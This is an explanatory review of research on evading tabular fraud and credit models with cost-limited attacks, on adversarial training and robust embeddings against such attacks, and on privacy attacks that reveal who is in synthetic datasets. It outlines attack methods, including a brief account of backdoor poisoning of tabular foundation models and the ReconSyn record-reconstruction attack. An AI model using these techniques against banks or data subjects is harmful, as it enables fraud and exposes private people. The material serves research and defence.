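Against the TabNet fraud model, an attacker with a budget could turn close to 100% of the payments in the test data into successful attacks, with an average profit of about $125. Across the three models, the average profit ranged from about $10 to $125. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, because that model had learned little about fraud that an attacker could exploit. It was right only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

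The profit figures cover only successful attacks and count the full transaction amount as gain. A thief who resells stolen goods at a discount would earn less. On the loan data, the average profits were far larger, between $400,000 and $600,000, because Kireev and colleagues counted the whole loan as the attacker's gain. That assumption fits an applicant who never repays the loan, but not one who lies about their income and then repays it.

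Kireev and colleagues also compared their attack with projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers that repeatedly follows the gradient and then brings the result back within the allowed limit. They adapted it to categorical features and to their costs, and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Universal Greedy succeeded more often and at lower cost under every budget they tried, even though it used only the model's scores while the gradient attack needed white-box access. The comparison covers only TabNet, because the gradient attack needs a model with usable gradients. They acknowledge that it is also not quite like for like, because no earlier attack used the same kind of cost.

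### Who sets the costs?

Attackers can check the price of a stolen card, but defenders have to estimate it, as Kireev and colleagues did. They took the price of a payment card and of a SIM card, $10, from darknet markets. Other prices in the loan experiment are little more than placeholders: $0.10 to apply on a different weekday, $1 to raise the applicant's income by $1, $100 to temporarily transfer a car to the applicant and $1,000 for a fake university diploma.

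The most elaborate price is for improving a credit score. In a practice called piggybacking, a person with a good credit record shares a credit account with someone else for a fee. Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal moves the buyer's score halfway to the maximum of 1, so the cost of going from x to x′ is

C · log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)),

where C is the price of one deal. They set C at $10,000 as an example. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one deal, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the second improvement is only a fifth as large. A distance between scores would miss this completely. But nobody outside the credit agencies knows exactly how they calculate scores, and Kireev and colleagues say that their model is not fully realistic.

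A defender can safely underestimate what an attack costs, because a model that resists attacks at the estimated cost also resists them if they cost more. If the attacker wants a profit, the defender also needs to avoid underestimating the gain, since a larger gain can justify more spending.

A lower bound on cost must hold for whole attacks as well as single changes, which makes it harder to find. A criminal who buys a stolen identity may get a card and a matching email account together for less than the two would cost separately. Adding up the separate prices then overestimates the cost of the attack, even if each price is correct. The defender could avoid this by assuming that each field costs almost nothing to change, but would then have to build a model that withstands almost any change to those fields.

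The attacker's costs do not include any charge for querying the model. The attacker can submit as many records as they like and see the model's score each time, and the search can take thousands of evaluations. A real bank is unlikely to reveal its scores, and it may block a card after a few suspicious payments. Assuming free queries is safe for a defender because it makes the attacker stronger, but it also means that a criminal would probably earn less than the $125.

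Kireev and colleagues also tested attackers who can change the gain. They let the fraudster increase the amount of a payment at a cost of $1 for every extra dollar, and the attacks on undefended models gave much the same results as before. But at that cost, the fraudster makes no extra profit by stealing more, so we learn little from the test about a fraudster who can turn a $200 payment into a $2,000 one for free.

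They see their dependence on such estimates as the main limitation of their work. The defender has to get the attacker's goal, costs, budget and gains roughly right. They call for more research on what happens when one of these estimates is wrong.

### When fields depend on one another

The experiments avoid fields that depend on one another, though many real tables have them. The monthly payment on a loan, for example, depends on the amount, the interest rate and the number of months. For a $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month, it is $332.14. If an applicant asks for $9,000 instead, the payment has to fall to $298.93, and a record with the old payment is invalid.

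This is a problem for a graph in which each step changes one field. Changing only the amount or only the payment produces an invalid record, so a search that excludes invalid records can't get from one valid loan to the other, and may find no attack even though one exists. The graph would need a single step that changes both fields, with a single price.

*FraudBench* shows how much the treatment of such rules can matter. On data from Lending Club, an online loan company, when its gradient attack ignored the rules, an average of only 3.7 successful attacks were valid records. When the attack recalculated the monthly payment after every step, the number rose to 2,071. It rose again, to 2,832.3, when the attack also left alone the fields that a borrower cannot edit, such as credit-bureau records. This restriction gave the attacker fewer options, but it also stopped the attack from breaking other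 rules.

On the IEEE-CIS payments, the same restriction had the opposite effect. Keeping the categories valid raised the number of successful attacks from 0 to 93.7, and restricting the attacker to fields a customer controls cut it to 4.3. The model relied mainly on information held by the payment company, which the attacker could not change.

These results look much better for the bank than the 45% success rate that Kireev and colleagues found on the same dataset, but the models, fields and limits on the attacker were different. *FraudBench* allows each number in the encoded record to change by at most 0.1. Categories are encoded as ones and zeros, so a change that small can never make a different category's number the largest, and the step that keeps the record valid restores the original category. The attacker therefore cannot switch to another type of card, a change that Kireev and colleagues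 price at $20. An evaluation with a distance limit misses this kind of attack, and *FraudBench* lists monetary budgets as future work.

*CaFA* tries to reduce the expert work needed to define costs and rules. It criticises the 2023 study for needing a price for every field, and instead tries to change few fields and to keep each change small relative to the field's range. It also searches a dataset for rules that nearly all its records obey. On a bank's marketing data, 5,000 rules found this way accepted 88.3% of real records and caught 75.1% of records the researchers had altered to break a known rule.

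*CaFA* tested whether its attacks would work on real web pages by trying to edit 11 phishing pages by hand to match the records the attack had produced. At best, about 55% of the pages got past the detector. Using the automatically discovered rules worked no better than simply changing as few fields as possible, because the rules missed subtle relationships, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page. Eleven pages are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a record can satisfy thousands of rules and still describe a page that nobody can build.

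### Cost in earlier and newer research

The idea that attackers minimise cost predates most work on adversarial images. Kireev and colleagues recount that Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek used it in 2005 to study how attackers evade classifiers. Researchers largely abandoned it after 2013, when the discovery that tiny changes could fool image classifiers turned their attention to mathematical distance. The 2023 study adds a cost that can take almost any form, a gain that varies between targets, and attacks and defences that use both.

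Earlier research on decision trees did account for an attacker's costs, but mostly by setting a separate limit on each field. Such limits make the calculations easier but don't directly limit the total. If an attacker may spend up to $10 on each of ten fields, the whole attack can cost $100. Lowering the limits to exclude that attack would also exclude a $10 change to a single field.

Research on strategic classification comes closer to modelling the profit limit. It studies people who change their records to get a better decision, and compares what they gain with what the change costs. It usually doesn't treat them as adversaries, and it typically gives every favourable decision the same value, so a $2,000 loan counts as much as a $200,000 one. Kireev and colleagues set out to remove this assumption of equal value.

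Other security researchers study attacks in the problem space, which change the actual web page, program or payment instead of the numbers that describe it. Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues published a general framework for such attacks in 2020. Kireev and colleagues present their method as an instance of this framework because their search considers only records the attacker could produce. But somebody still has to decide which records those are, and the phishing pages show how difficult that can be.

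More recent work has adopted realistic rules more readily than realistic costs. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks on tabular models in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 13 were adapted from attacks on images, usually with extra steps to keep the records valid. *TabAttackBench* (2025), which compares attacks on 11 datasets, took its methods from image benchmarks, choosing attacks that would also run on tables. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) instead proposes a threat model specifically for credit card fraud, in which the attacker uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find transactions that the detector accepts. According to the paper, only a handful of studies have examined attacks on card fraud detectors.

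Research on newer kinds of model also uses the distance limit. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attack models that learn a task from labelled records supplied with the new record in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. In their evasion test on network traffic, every field can change by up to the same standardised amount. They caution that the altered records may not correspond to traffic anyone could send.

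They also test an attacker who tampers with the labelled records. Altering 10 of the 2,000 records was enough to plant a pattern that made the two models accept about 96% and 99.7% of the malicious traffic that carried it. The costs in the 2023 study cover only changes to the record the attacker submits. A bank using such a model would also have to estimate what it costs to slip ten false examples into its data.

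## Can fraud and credit models be trained to resist attack?

A bank can prepare its fraud model for attackers by attacking the model during training, a technique called adversarial training. A program alters each training record until it misleads the current model, then adjusts the model to classify the altered record correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues found adversarial training in 18 of the studies they reviewed, more than any other defence. Kireev and colleagues adapted it to attackers who have a budget or want a minimum profit.

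### Why the exact attack is too slow

Ordinary training looks for parameters that keep the loss small. The loss, ℓ, is a number that grows as the model's score for a record moves away from the right answer. Adversarial training minimises the loss that remains after an attacker has made each record as misleading as the budget allows:

min Σ max ℓ(f(x′), y).

The maximum is over every altered record x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ B, the sum is over all training records x with their true labels y, and the minimum is over the model's parameters. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the attacker tries to maximize the loss while the defender tries to minimize that worst case. Any change to the parameters can create a new weakness, so the program has to repeat the attacks throughout training.

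The Universal Greedy attack queries the model thousands of times to alter one record. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) put the time at 1 to 10 seconds per record in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, a follow-up to the first study. At one second per record, one pass through 100,000 records would take about 28 hours, and the 400 passes that the first study's payment model needed would take 15 months.

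Image researchers avoid such delays with projected gradient descent, because one gradient calculation shows how to change every pixel at once. The method needs inputs that can change by fractions and a quick way to move an input that has changed too much back to the nearest allowed point. Payment records meet neither requirement. For example, the device type can't change partway from an iPhone to another device.

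### Training against a simulated attacker

Kireev and colleagues therefore train against a simulated attacker who can make every change a real attacker can, plus some that are impossible in practice. They first encode each record as a list of numbers, using ones and zeros for categorical fields, as with the bot data, and leaving most numerical fields unchanged. Where the cost of changing a numerical field is not proportional to the size of the change, rescaling the field can make it proportional. For example, if the model receives log₂(1 − x) instead of a credit score x, each piggybacking deal changes the number by exactly 1.

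The next step replaces the true cost with a relaxed cost that is never higher. For a categorical field, the relaxed cost is half the L1 distance multiplied by the price of the cheapest change to that field. Switching from Android to iPhone is an L1 distance of 2, so the relaxed cost is the full $0.10. For a numerical field, the relaxed cost is charged per unit, and the price can differ between raising and lowering the value. The estimate can safely be too low, as with the A* heuristic, because every attack that the real attacker can afford remains affordable in the simulation.

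All the points within the budget then lie in a weighted L1 ball,

Σ wⱼ|δⱼ| ≤ B,

where δⱼ is the change in the jth number and wⱼ its price per unit. The ball is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a fast algorithm can find the point in it nearest to any point outside.

Projected gradient descent can now run inside the ball for 20 steps, returning to the nearest affordable point whenever a step goes over budget. Suppose the budget is $3 and a step has changed two numbers by 3 and 2, at prices of $1 and $2 per unit, for a total of $7. The nearest affordable changes are 2.2 and 0.4, which cost $2.20 and $0.80. The projection reduces the second change more because its price is higher. For a profit-seeking attacker, the budget B becomes g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative.

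The simulation is fast, but it allows records that could not exist. A fraudster with $10 cannot buy a $20 card, yet the simulated attacker can spend $10 to go halfway to a new card type. The numbers for a field also don't have to add up to 1, so if each device change costs $0.10, a $10 budget can raise the number for "iPhone" from 0 to 200. Training against such records can make a model less accurate without stopping any attack that a criminal could carry out.

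### Two baselines

Kireev and colleagues compare their defences with two simple baselines. The first is an undefended model, which shows the accuracy achievable without a defence. The second is a model trained and tested with every field an attacker could change set to zero. Attacks limited to those fields have no effect on this second model, so a more elaborate defence is worthwhile only if it is more accurate than this model.

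| Dataset | Undefended | Manipulable fields removed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS payments | 0.755 | 0.685 | 0.500 |
| HomeCredit loans | 0.680 | 0.556 | 0.501 |
| TwitterBot accounts | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.566 |

On the bot data, removing the fields the attacker can change lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points and stops every attack in the threat model. Even a perfect defence that kept the undefended model's accuracy would be only 0.2 points more accurate, so Kireev and colleagues left this dataset out of their defence tests. On the loan data, the attacker can change 28 of the 33 fields, and a model without them does little better than guessing, so adversarial training could preserve much more accuracy there.

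### When the defender assumes the wrong attacker

Kireev and colleagues trained TabNet networks because the training method requires gradients. They tested the networks with the Universal Greedy attack, which is limited to real records. This attack sometimes misses a low-cost way to fool a model, so the results are evidence of robustness but do not prove it.

The training worked when the defender guessed the attacker's goal correctly. Attackers made substantial profits only by spending more than the budget the model was trained to resist. But a model was vulnerable if the defender had greatly underestimated that budget. An attacker with $1,000 could still make high profits against a loan model trained for a $10 budget. On the payment data, a model trained against profit-seekers was vulnerable only to attackers who would accept a smaller profit than the defender had assumed.

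More surprisingly, on the loan data, training with τ at $1 million cut the success rate of attacks by 40% without affecting accuracy, even though the simulated attacker at that setting targets only loans above $1 million. Training with τ below $500,000 did not fully stop attackers who wanted larger profits.

A bank may not know which kind of attacker it faces. Utility-based training, which assumes the attacker seeks a profit, also made the payment and loan models more robust to attackers with a fixed budget. The benefit grew as the assumed minimum profit fell, because a lower minimum lets the simulated attacker spend more.

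Training for a fixed budget when attackers seek profit was the worse mistake. On the payment data, it helped against profit-seekers, but at a budget of $30 it reduced accuracy so much that removing the fields a fraudster can change was the better choice. This is unsurprising, because $30 pays for every possible change, and a model that resists all of them can hardly use those fields. On the loan data, training for a fixed budget barely helped, and a model trained for a $4,000 budget even raised the profit-seeker's average gain.

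A likely reason for the weak protection is that $4,000 is tiny beside the value of the loans, and an attacker seeking profit would spend far more to get one. The higher gain is an average over successful attacks only. If a defence stops attacks on small loans but not on large ones, this average can rise while the attacker's total profit falls.

Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-based training when the defender doesn't know the attacker's goal. Against profit-seekers, it consistently balanced accuracy and robustness better than cost-based training. Against attackers with a fixed budget, cost-based training was better for small budgets and utility-based training for the largest. They assume, however, that the attacker cannot change the gain from an attack. When the fraudster could also raise the payment amount, every utility-trained model still did better than an undefended one, but stricter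 training no longer reliably increased protection.

### Robust embeddings for decision trees

The follow-up makes the simulation more precise and extends the defence to decision trees, which are often more accurate than neural networks on tabular data. Kireev and colleagues give each field a table of prices for changing any value to any other, whereas the first method applied the lowest price to every change in a field. A fraudster can buy a Yahoo email address for $0.12, but an EarthLink address requires an internet contract that costs about $50, and some domains no longer accept new users. With separate prices, a model can treat an expensive address as a sign of an honest customer.

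Their new training attack, Cat-PGD, also requires the numbers for each field to be non-negative and add up to 1. This rules out the 200 in the "iPhone" position, though a card that is half Visa and half Mastercard remains possible. After each gradient step, Cat-PGD alternates between correcting the numbers to meet this requirement and bringing the attack back within budget, until both conditions hold. It divides numerical fields into ten ranges so that it can treat them as categories too. On all three datasets in the follow-up, Cat-PGD gave TabNet higher accuracy than the first method, both on ordinary records and under attack.

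Decision trees have no gradients, so Kireev and colleagues train a neural network and give the trees its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent each category. Training alternates between adjusting the rest of the network on ordinary records and adjusting the embeddings on attacked ones, which concentrates the robustness in the embeddings.

Giving these embeddings directly to a tree barely helps, because a tree can separate two categories however close their numbers are. Kireev and colleagues therefore merge categories with similar embeddings and give each group the average of its members' embeddings. If Gmail and Yahoo are merged, the tree receives identical numbers for both, and a fraudster gains nothing by switching between them. The method loses some of the information in a field, but less than the second baseline, which discards all of it.

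Accuracy under attack depends on both the merging and the embeddings. On applications for bank accounts, merging raised the accuracy under attack of a model made of one-split trees from 48.3% to 70.9%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary records from 74.9% to 71.6%. With the same amount of merging, accuracy under attack was only 53.3% with embeddings from standard adversarial training and 44.7% with random ones.

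The main tests used payments, account applications and simulated card purchases. Attackers had budgets large enough to make most of the changes that Kireev and colleagues considered possible. Each cell below gives the accuracy on ordinary records, followed by the accuracy under attack.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Without robust embeddings | With robust embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS payments, $10 | Random forest | 83.6% / 48.0% | 81.0% / 81.0% |
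| IEEE-CIS payments, $10 | LightGBM | 81.2% / 53.9% | 79.3% / 78.5% |
| Account applications, $1 | Random forest | 72.3% / 42.8% | 65.8% / 65.8% |
| Account applications, $1 | LightGBM | 74.1% / 49.2% | 68.1% / 67.5% |
| Card purchases, $100 | Random forest | 78.0% / 55.2% | 73.4% / 66.7% |
| Card purchases, $100 | LightGBM | 83.1% / 69.9% | 79.6% / 72.5% |

With the defence, the attack no longer lowers the random forest's accuracy on the payment data, but accuracy on ordinary records falls by 2.6 percentage points. If all errors count equally, the defence is worthwhile once about 7% of fraudsters disguise their payments. For LightGBM on the card purchases, that threshold is about 57%. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that even a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit of preventing attacks. They also balanced their datasets, whereas at a real bank honest payments far outnumber fraudulent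 ones, so mistakes about honest customers would matter more.

The main comparison omits the first study's second baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 81.0% a random forest would keep if it ignored the device and the email address. It includes an older defence for trees that limits L1 distance and ignores prices. On the payment data, one-split trees trained with this defence reached 11.1% under attack, against 66.3% with robust embeddings. The older method took 233 minutes to train, and the new one took less than ten.

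Longer training does not always make a model more resistant to attack. When Kireev and colleagues trained a payment model to resist attackers with a $100 budget, its accuracy under attack rose from 51.5% after one pass through the data to 61.2% after 15, then fell to 52.1% after 30. They stopped training early in such cases, but a bank could do so only if it kept testing the model with a realistic attack during training.

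### Tabular robustness in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training can work very well on one model and ruin another. In a later benchmark, *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) evaluated more than 200 neural networks on five tasks, using an attack that combines a gradient method with evolutionary search. On the loan data, accuracy was measured only on loans that the model should refuse. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of a network called TabTransformer under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%, but another network, VIME, improved only from 2.4% to 10.4%. STG withstood the attack fairly well without adversarial training, at 53.6%, but fell to 12.1% after it. TabNet, the network in the first EPFL study, refused none of these loans after adversarial training, even when their records were unaltered.

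The benchmark's malware detectors needed no defence, as all five kept at least 93% accuracy under attack. Simonetto and colleagues also tried adding artificial records to the training data. No technique was best in every comparison, but the simplest, which mixes the fields of two records from the same class, came first in 7 of the 20.

Tabular foundation models, which learn from supplied labelled records, are no safer by default. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested two, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on the same loan data. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to 9.0% and 10.2% under attack. Retraining TabPFNv2 on attacked records raised its accuracy under attack only to 12.0%. Replacing some of the labelled records with attacked versions, without changing the model, raised it to 41.2% with no loss of accuracy on ordinary records. That is still well below the 69.9% that an adversarially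 trained TabTransformer reached in the same study.

How strong a defence appears depends on the attack used to test it. When the researchers prepared TabPFNv2's labelled records with the gradient attack alone, the model scored 94.7% against that attack on a phishing task, but 25.9% against the combined attack, almost the same as with no defence. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in loans between private individuals. Training against one gradient attack also helped against other gradient attacks, but did little against records corrupted without using gradients. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even protection.

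In tests on network traffic, Nassiri and colleagues found that large random changes fooled TabICL almost as often as optimised ones. A high attack success rate against such a model may therefore mean that the model is sensitive to altered records in general, which a defender would want to fix even without an adversary.

These benchmarks have not settled whether attacks should be limited by distance or by cost. Simonetto and colleagues limit the L2 distance because, they say, nobody has tested the various measures of imperceptibility against human judgement. They list the first EPFL study's cost model among those measures, although it was meant to replace imperceptibility. Human judgement could not establish whether that model is accurate, because its accuracy depends on what a stolen card or an email address costs. A bank that wants to know what a fraudster could do with $30 therefore learns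 little from TabTransformer's 70.3%.

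## Does synthetic data hide the people in the original records?

Research on fraud and credit models needs records about real people, which banks and hospitals can seldom share with outsiders. They could instead publish synthetic data from a generative model, an approach vendors promote for work on fraud and medical anomalies, among other uses. Stadler and colleagues tested whether someone with the published data could still work out who was in the original records. They found that synthetic data almost fully protected ordinary people but often failed to protect people with unusual records.

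### How artificial records can give a person away

A generative model learns which values occur in a table and how they occur together, then produces new rows with similar patterns. Stadler and colleagues tested three generators with no built-in privacy protection. IndHist counts how often each value occurs in each field and fills in the fields independently, so it can produce a record of a maternity patient aged 90. BayNet also learns how fields depend on one another, although in these tests each field could depend directly on only one other. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to generate artificial records and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

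Older anonymised files usually keep one row per person, with the name removed and some details made vaguer. An attacker who knows enough about somebody can often find that person's row. A synthetic file has no such row, so many vendors and researchers concluded that attackers would have nothing to find. Stadler and colleagues quote a claim that synthetic datasets "contain no personal data".

This argument is incomplete because the generator learned its patterns from the original records. Suppose 999 patients have hospital bills that average $30,000, with a standard deviation of $50,000, and one more patient has a bill of $2 million. That patient raises the average to about $32,000 and more than doubles the variance, which measures how widely the bills are spread. A generator that reproduces the average and variance passes both changes on to the synthetic file, even if none of its rows resembles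 the patient's. An attacker who knows the bill's size can look for those changes. A $31,000 bill would barely change either statistic.

### The membership game

Stadler and colleagues set up membership inference as a game between an attacker and a data holder. The attacker names a target whose record they already know. The data holder draws 999 other records at random, then tosses a coin to decide whether to add the target's record or somebody else's. The attacker receives either these 1,000 raw records or 1,000 synthetic ones made from them, and guesses whether the target's record was among the originals.

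The attacker's advantage compares how often they guess "in" when the target is in the data with how often they do so when the target is not:

advantage = P(guess "in" | target in) − P(guess "in" | target out).

Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and an attacker who is always right has an advantage of 1. With the raw records, the attacker only has to look for the target's row, so the advantage is 1. The privacy gain is the amount by which the advantage falls when the holder publishes synthetic data instead:

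privacy gain = 1 − advantage with synthetic data.

If the attacker guesses "in" 90% of the time when the target is in the data and 20% of the time when the target is not, the advantage is 0.7 and the privacy gain is 0.3. This attacker wins 85% of the games. At a privacy gain of 0.8, an attacker would win 60%.

The coin toss gives the target an even chance of being in the data, which is seldom the case in practice. If only one in 100 of the people checked were in the data, the attacker in the example would be wrong about 96% of the people they flagged. A low privacy gain therefore shows that the file reveals something about the target, but the attacker may need other evidence to be confident that the target was in the data.

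To learn what trace the target leaves, the attacker trains imitation generators called shadow models. This requires knowing how the data holder trains the generator and having a reference set of similar records. The attacker draws several training sets from the reference records, trains a generator on each and labels the resulting synthetic files "out". They then add the target to the same training sets, repeat the process and label the new files "in". Finally, they train a classifier to tell the two kinds of file apart and apply it to the data holder's file.

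A whole synthetic file contains too many numbers for the classifier to learn from easily, so the attacker first reduces it to a shorter list of features. Stadler and colleagues tried three feature sets:

- The naive set has the mean, median and variance of each numerical field, and the number of categories in each categorical field along with the most and least common ones.
- The histogram set records how often each value, or range of values, occurs in each field.
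- The correlation set measures how strongly each pair of fields is related.

The attack can work only if the target's record changes some of these features and the generator carries the change over into the synthetic file.

### Who remained exposed

The experiments used two datasets, Adult and Texas. Adult has 45,222 records from the 1994 US census, with fields such as education and income. Texas has 50,000 records of hospital stays in 2013. The attacker had 10,000 reference records and trained ten shadow models. For each dataset, Stadler and colleagues attacked five people chosen at random and five outliers, whose records contained a rare category or an extreme number. Three of the Texas outliers had very high charges, and the other two had an unusually high risk of death and severity of illness.

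The random targets had a privacy gain close to 1. But when the attacker used the naive features, four of the five Texas outliers had an average gain below 0.8 with all three generators. One had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN, so publishing synthetic data protected that patient hardly any better than publishing the original records.

The gain depended heavily on the generator. Under the naive attack, three of the Texas outliers had gains below 0.3 with CTGAN, whereas the gain in this group reached 0.77 with IndHist. The gain also depended on which features the attacker used. On the Adult data with IndHist, the lowest gain was 0.64 under the naive attack but below 0.32 when the attacker used correlations, and a different person was then the most exposed.

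That result is surprising because IndHist fills in each field independently. Stadler and colleagues take it as evidence that a generator can preserve features it was not designed to capture. The encoding may partly explain the result. Their correlation set gives every category its own column of ones and zeros, and two categories of the same field can never occur together. The correlation between the columns of two such categories therefore depends on how common each category is, which IndHist reproduces.

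To predict who will remain exposed, a data holder would have to know which features an attacker will examine and which of those the generator will preserve. The holder can't know what the attacker will examine, and it is especially hard to predict which features CTGAN will preserve because it learns during training which patterns to imitate. A test with one attack can therefore miss people whom another attack would expose.

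Later comparisons of attacks support this. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023, final version 2025), Ganev and De Cristofaro ran several attacks on one outlier from a smaller version of the Adult dataset. They scored each attack by the chance that it ranks a synthetic file made with the outlier's record above one made without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Against CTGAN, the attack of Stadler and colleagues scored 0.65, and another, which summarises the file by running many random queries on it, scored 0.80. Against a different generator, DPGAN, both scored 0.95. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports a similar problem with attacks on trained models, where different attacks pick out different subsets of the training data.

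The main weakness of the evidence from Stadler and colleagues is the small number of targets. In *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (2022), Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues object that a few hand-picked outliers cannot describe the privacy of a whole dataset. Their tool, Anonymeter, attacks thousands of records and runs about ten times as fast. Three of its four creators worked for Statice, which sells synthetic data software. The objection is still sound, because ten targets per dataset are enough to prove that some people remain exposed but not to estimate how many.

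*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 13 privacy experts, who agreed that evaluators should test every record instead of selecting "vulnerable" ones in advance. An unusual record is not always the most exposed, so a hand-picked sample can miss the worst cases. On this view, the test by Stadler and colleagues may have understated the greatest risk. However, testing every record with their method takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to train new shadow models for each target.

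Pilgram and colleagues also question the usual example of harm, in which membership in a dataset of HIV patients reveals a diagnosis. In the membership game, the target comes from the same population as everyone else in the data. If everyone in that population has HIV, the attacker knows the target's diagnosis before the game starts.

An attacker who wants to discover the diagnosis has to search a much larger population. In a simulation using figures for Ottawa, the original data held 1,000 of the city's 2,172 young people with HIV. Someone who picks a target from those 2,172 has a 46% chance of picking a person in the data, even without looking at the synthetic file. The chance falls to 0.3% if they pick from all 322,835 young people in the city, and the simulated attack on this larger group was much less precise. Privacy gain is a better guide when the attacker already knows the diagnosis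 and wants to find out something else, such as whether the person took part in a drug trial.

### Guessing a missing field

In attribute inference, the attacker knows that a person is in the data and knows every field of their record except a sensitive one, which the attacker tries to infer. With raw data, the attacker can find the row that matches the known fields and read the missing value. If only synthetic data is published, the attacker instead trains a model on it to predict the sensitive field from the others.

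Stadler and colleagues again define the advantage as a difference, namely how often the attacker is right when the target's record is in the original data minus how often the attacker is right when it isn't. The subtraction removes whatever the attacker could have learned from other people's records. Giomi and colleagues complain that privacy gain does not separate privacy violations from the data's legitimate usefulness, but the subtraction is meant to do that.

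The attack targeted two fields, length of stay and race, in the records of the five Texas outliers. With synthetic data from BayNet, all five had close to the maximum privacy gain for length of stay, but the gain for race was low. Stadler and colleagues examined one of these patients more closely and found that the attacker had gained little from the raw data in the first place.

Suppose, for example, that an attacker can guess a patient's race correctly 95% of the time from other patients' records. Finding the patient's own row raises this to 100%, an advantage of 0.05. Synthetic data that reveals nothing about the patient then has a privacy gain of only 0.05, because there was little advantage to remove. In attribute inference, a low gain can mean either that the synthetic data leaks information or that the raw data did little additional harm, so a data holder also has to look at the advantage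 itself.

These results are more reassuring than the membership results, but they cover only two fields and five patients. They also leave out CTGAN, the generator that gave one Texas patient almost no protection in the membership game.

### Why similarity tests miss the risk

Many companies that sell synthetic data check its privacy by measuring how closely it resembles the real records. Ganev and De Cristofaro examined twelve vendors and found that five relied on such checks instead of offering differential privacy. Companies usually split the real records into two halves, train the generator on one, and use the other to measure how close two sets of real people's records normally are.

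The vendor then runs up to three tests. The first checks that exact copies of training records make up no larger a share of the synthetic file than of the held-back half. The second measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record and compares the 5th percentile of these distances with the same figure for the held-back half. The third does the same after dividing each distance by the distance to the second-nearest training record, which is supposed to protect outliers. Some vendors call a synthetic file that passes all three tests "truly anonymous".

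The membership attack of Stadler and colleagues can work without close copies of real records. The patient with the $2 million bill changes the average and the variance, and the attacker can detect this even if every synthetic patient is very different from that patient. A distance test cannot measure a person's effect on the file because it never compares what the generator produces with and without that person.

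The tests can also miss records that are almost exact copies. Ganev and De Cristofaro constructed a file that contained every outlier in the training data, each changed imperceptibly. They then added copies of one harmless record, five times as many as there were people in the training data. The file passed all three tests because these copies far outnumbered the few records with tiny distances. A file that reproduced the held-back half of the real records also passed, since its distances were identical to the ones the tests used as their standard.

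Some vendors delete synthetic records that lie too close to real ones, but the deletions can reveal information about the real records. In a simple two-dimensional example, Ganev and De Cristofaro generated many synthetic files, filtered them this way and found a hole around each outlier in the real data, which revealed its position. The holes were much harder to find in data with more fields, unless the attacker was looking for a particular record.

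The test results can reveal who was in the data if an attacker can request them repeatedly. Several vendors let customers generate as many files as they like and see the scores for each. An attacker can submit a file, add the target's record and submit it again. If the reported share of exact copies rises, the target was in the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro identified members perfectly with these two requests in under a second. To fill in a missing field, the attacker tries each possible value and sees which one produces a match.

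Their most ambitious attack, ReconSyn, recovers whole records without the attacker knowing anyone in the data beforehand. The attacker generates synthetic files and looks for records in sparsely populated regions, where outliers are likely to be. To measure how far a candidate is from the nearest real record, the attacker submits it together with many copies of a record whose distance is already known. The attacker then changes the candidate one field at a time, keeping changes that bring it closer, until the distance reaches zero.

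On the Adult data, the generated records included 0% to 44% of the outliers, depending on the generator. Adjusting the fields raised this to between 78% and 95%. Across all five datasets, ReconSyn recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers, even though every file it used had passed the privacy tests.

This attacker is much stronger than the one in the membership game, who sees only one synthetic file. A hospital that publishes one file and keeps the test scores private would not be vulnerable to ReconSyn. The tests would still give it no assurance, because the padded file, with its near-copies of outliers, could pass them.

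Comparing whole records can also understate the risk from an attacker who knows only a few fields, such as someone's age, sex and postcode. Pilgram and colleagues simulated an attacker who concludes that a person was in the original data whenever a synthetic record matches that person on a chosen set of fields. They tried every combination of 20 fields in ten health datasets. On average, the attack became less successful as the attacker used more fields, and even the best result fell sharply when the attacker had to match all 20.

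The 13 experts agreed that data holders should not report privacy using similarity scores alone. A synthetic record may closely resemble a real one that is too common to identify anyone. It may also match the details that identify a person while giving the wrong diagnosis. Pilgram and colleagues instead recommend measuring how well an attacker can infer membership and sensitive fields, as Stadler and colleagues did, but for everyone in the data. The panel could not agree on a default threshold for acceptable risk of membership inference, partly because the harm depends on the data.

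### Groups hidden by an average

Even a test that covers every record can mislead if the data holder reports only the average. Suppose an attacker has an advantage of 0.6 against 50 people in a dataset of 1,000 and none against the rest. The average advantage is 0.03, which looks harmless. If the 50 belong to the same minority, the average conceals a serious risk to that group.

Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues, including Troncoso, studied such differences in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), and call them disparate vulnerability. They attacked classifiers, so their figures don't apply directly to synthetic data, but they measured the attacker's success on the same scale, as an advantage over guessing.

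They first proved what determines the greatest advantage an attacker can have. Let W be whatever the attacker observes about a person, such as the model's loss on that person's record. The best possible attacker's advantage is

max |P(W ∈ T | member) − P(W ∈ T | non-member)|,

where the maximum runs over all sets T of possible observations. To reduce the advantage to zero, W must have the same distribution for people inside and outside the training data. To protect every group from an attacker who knows which group each person belongs to, this must also hold within each one.

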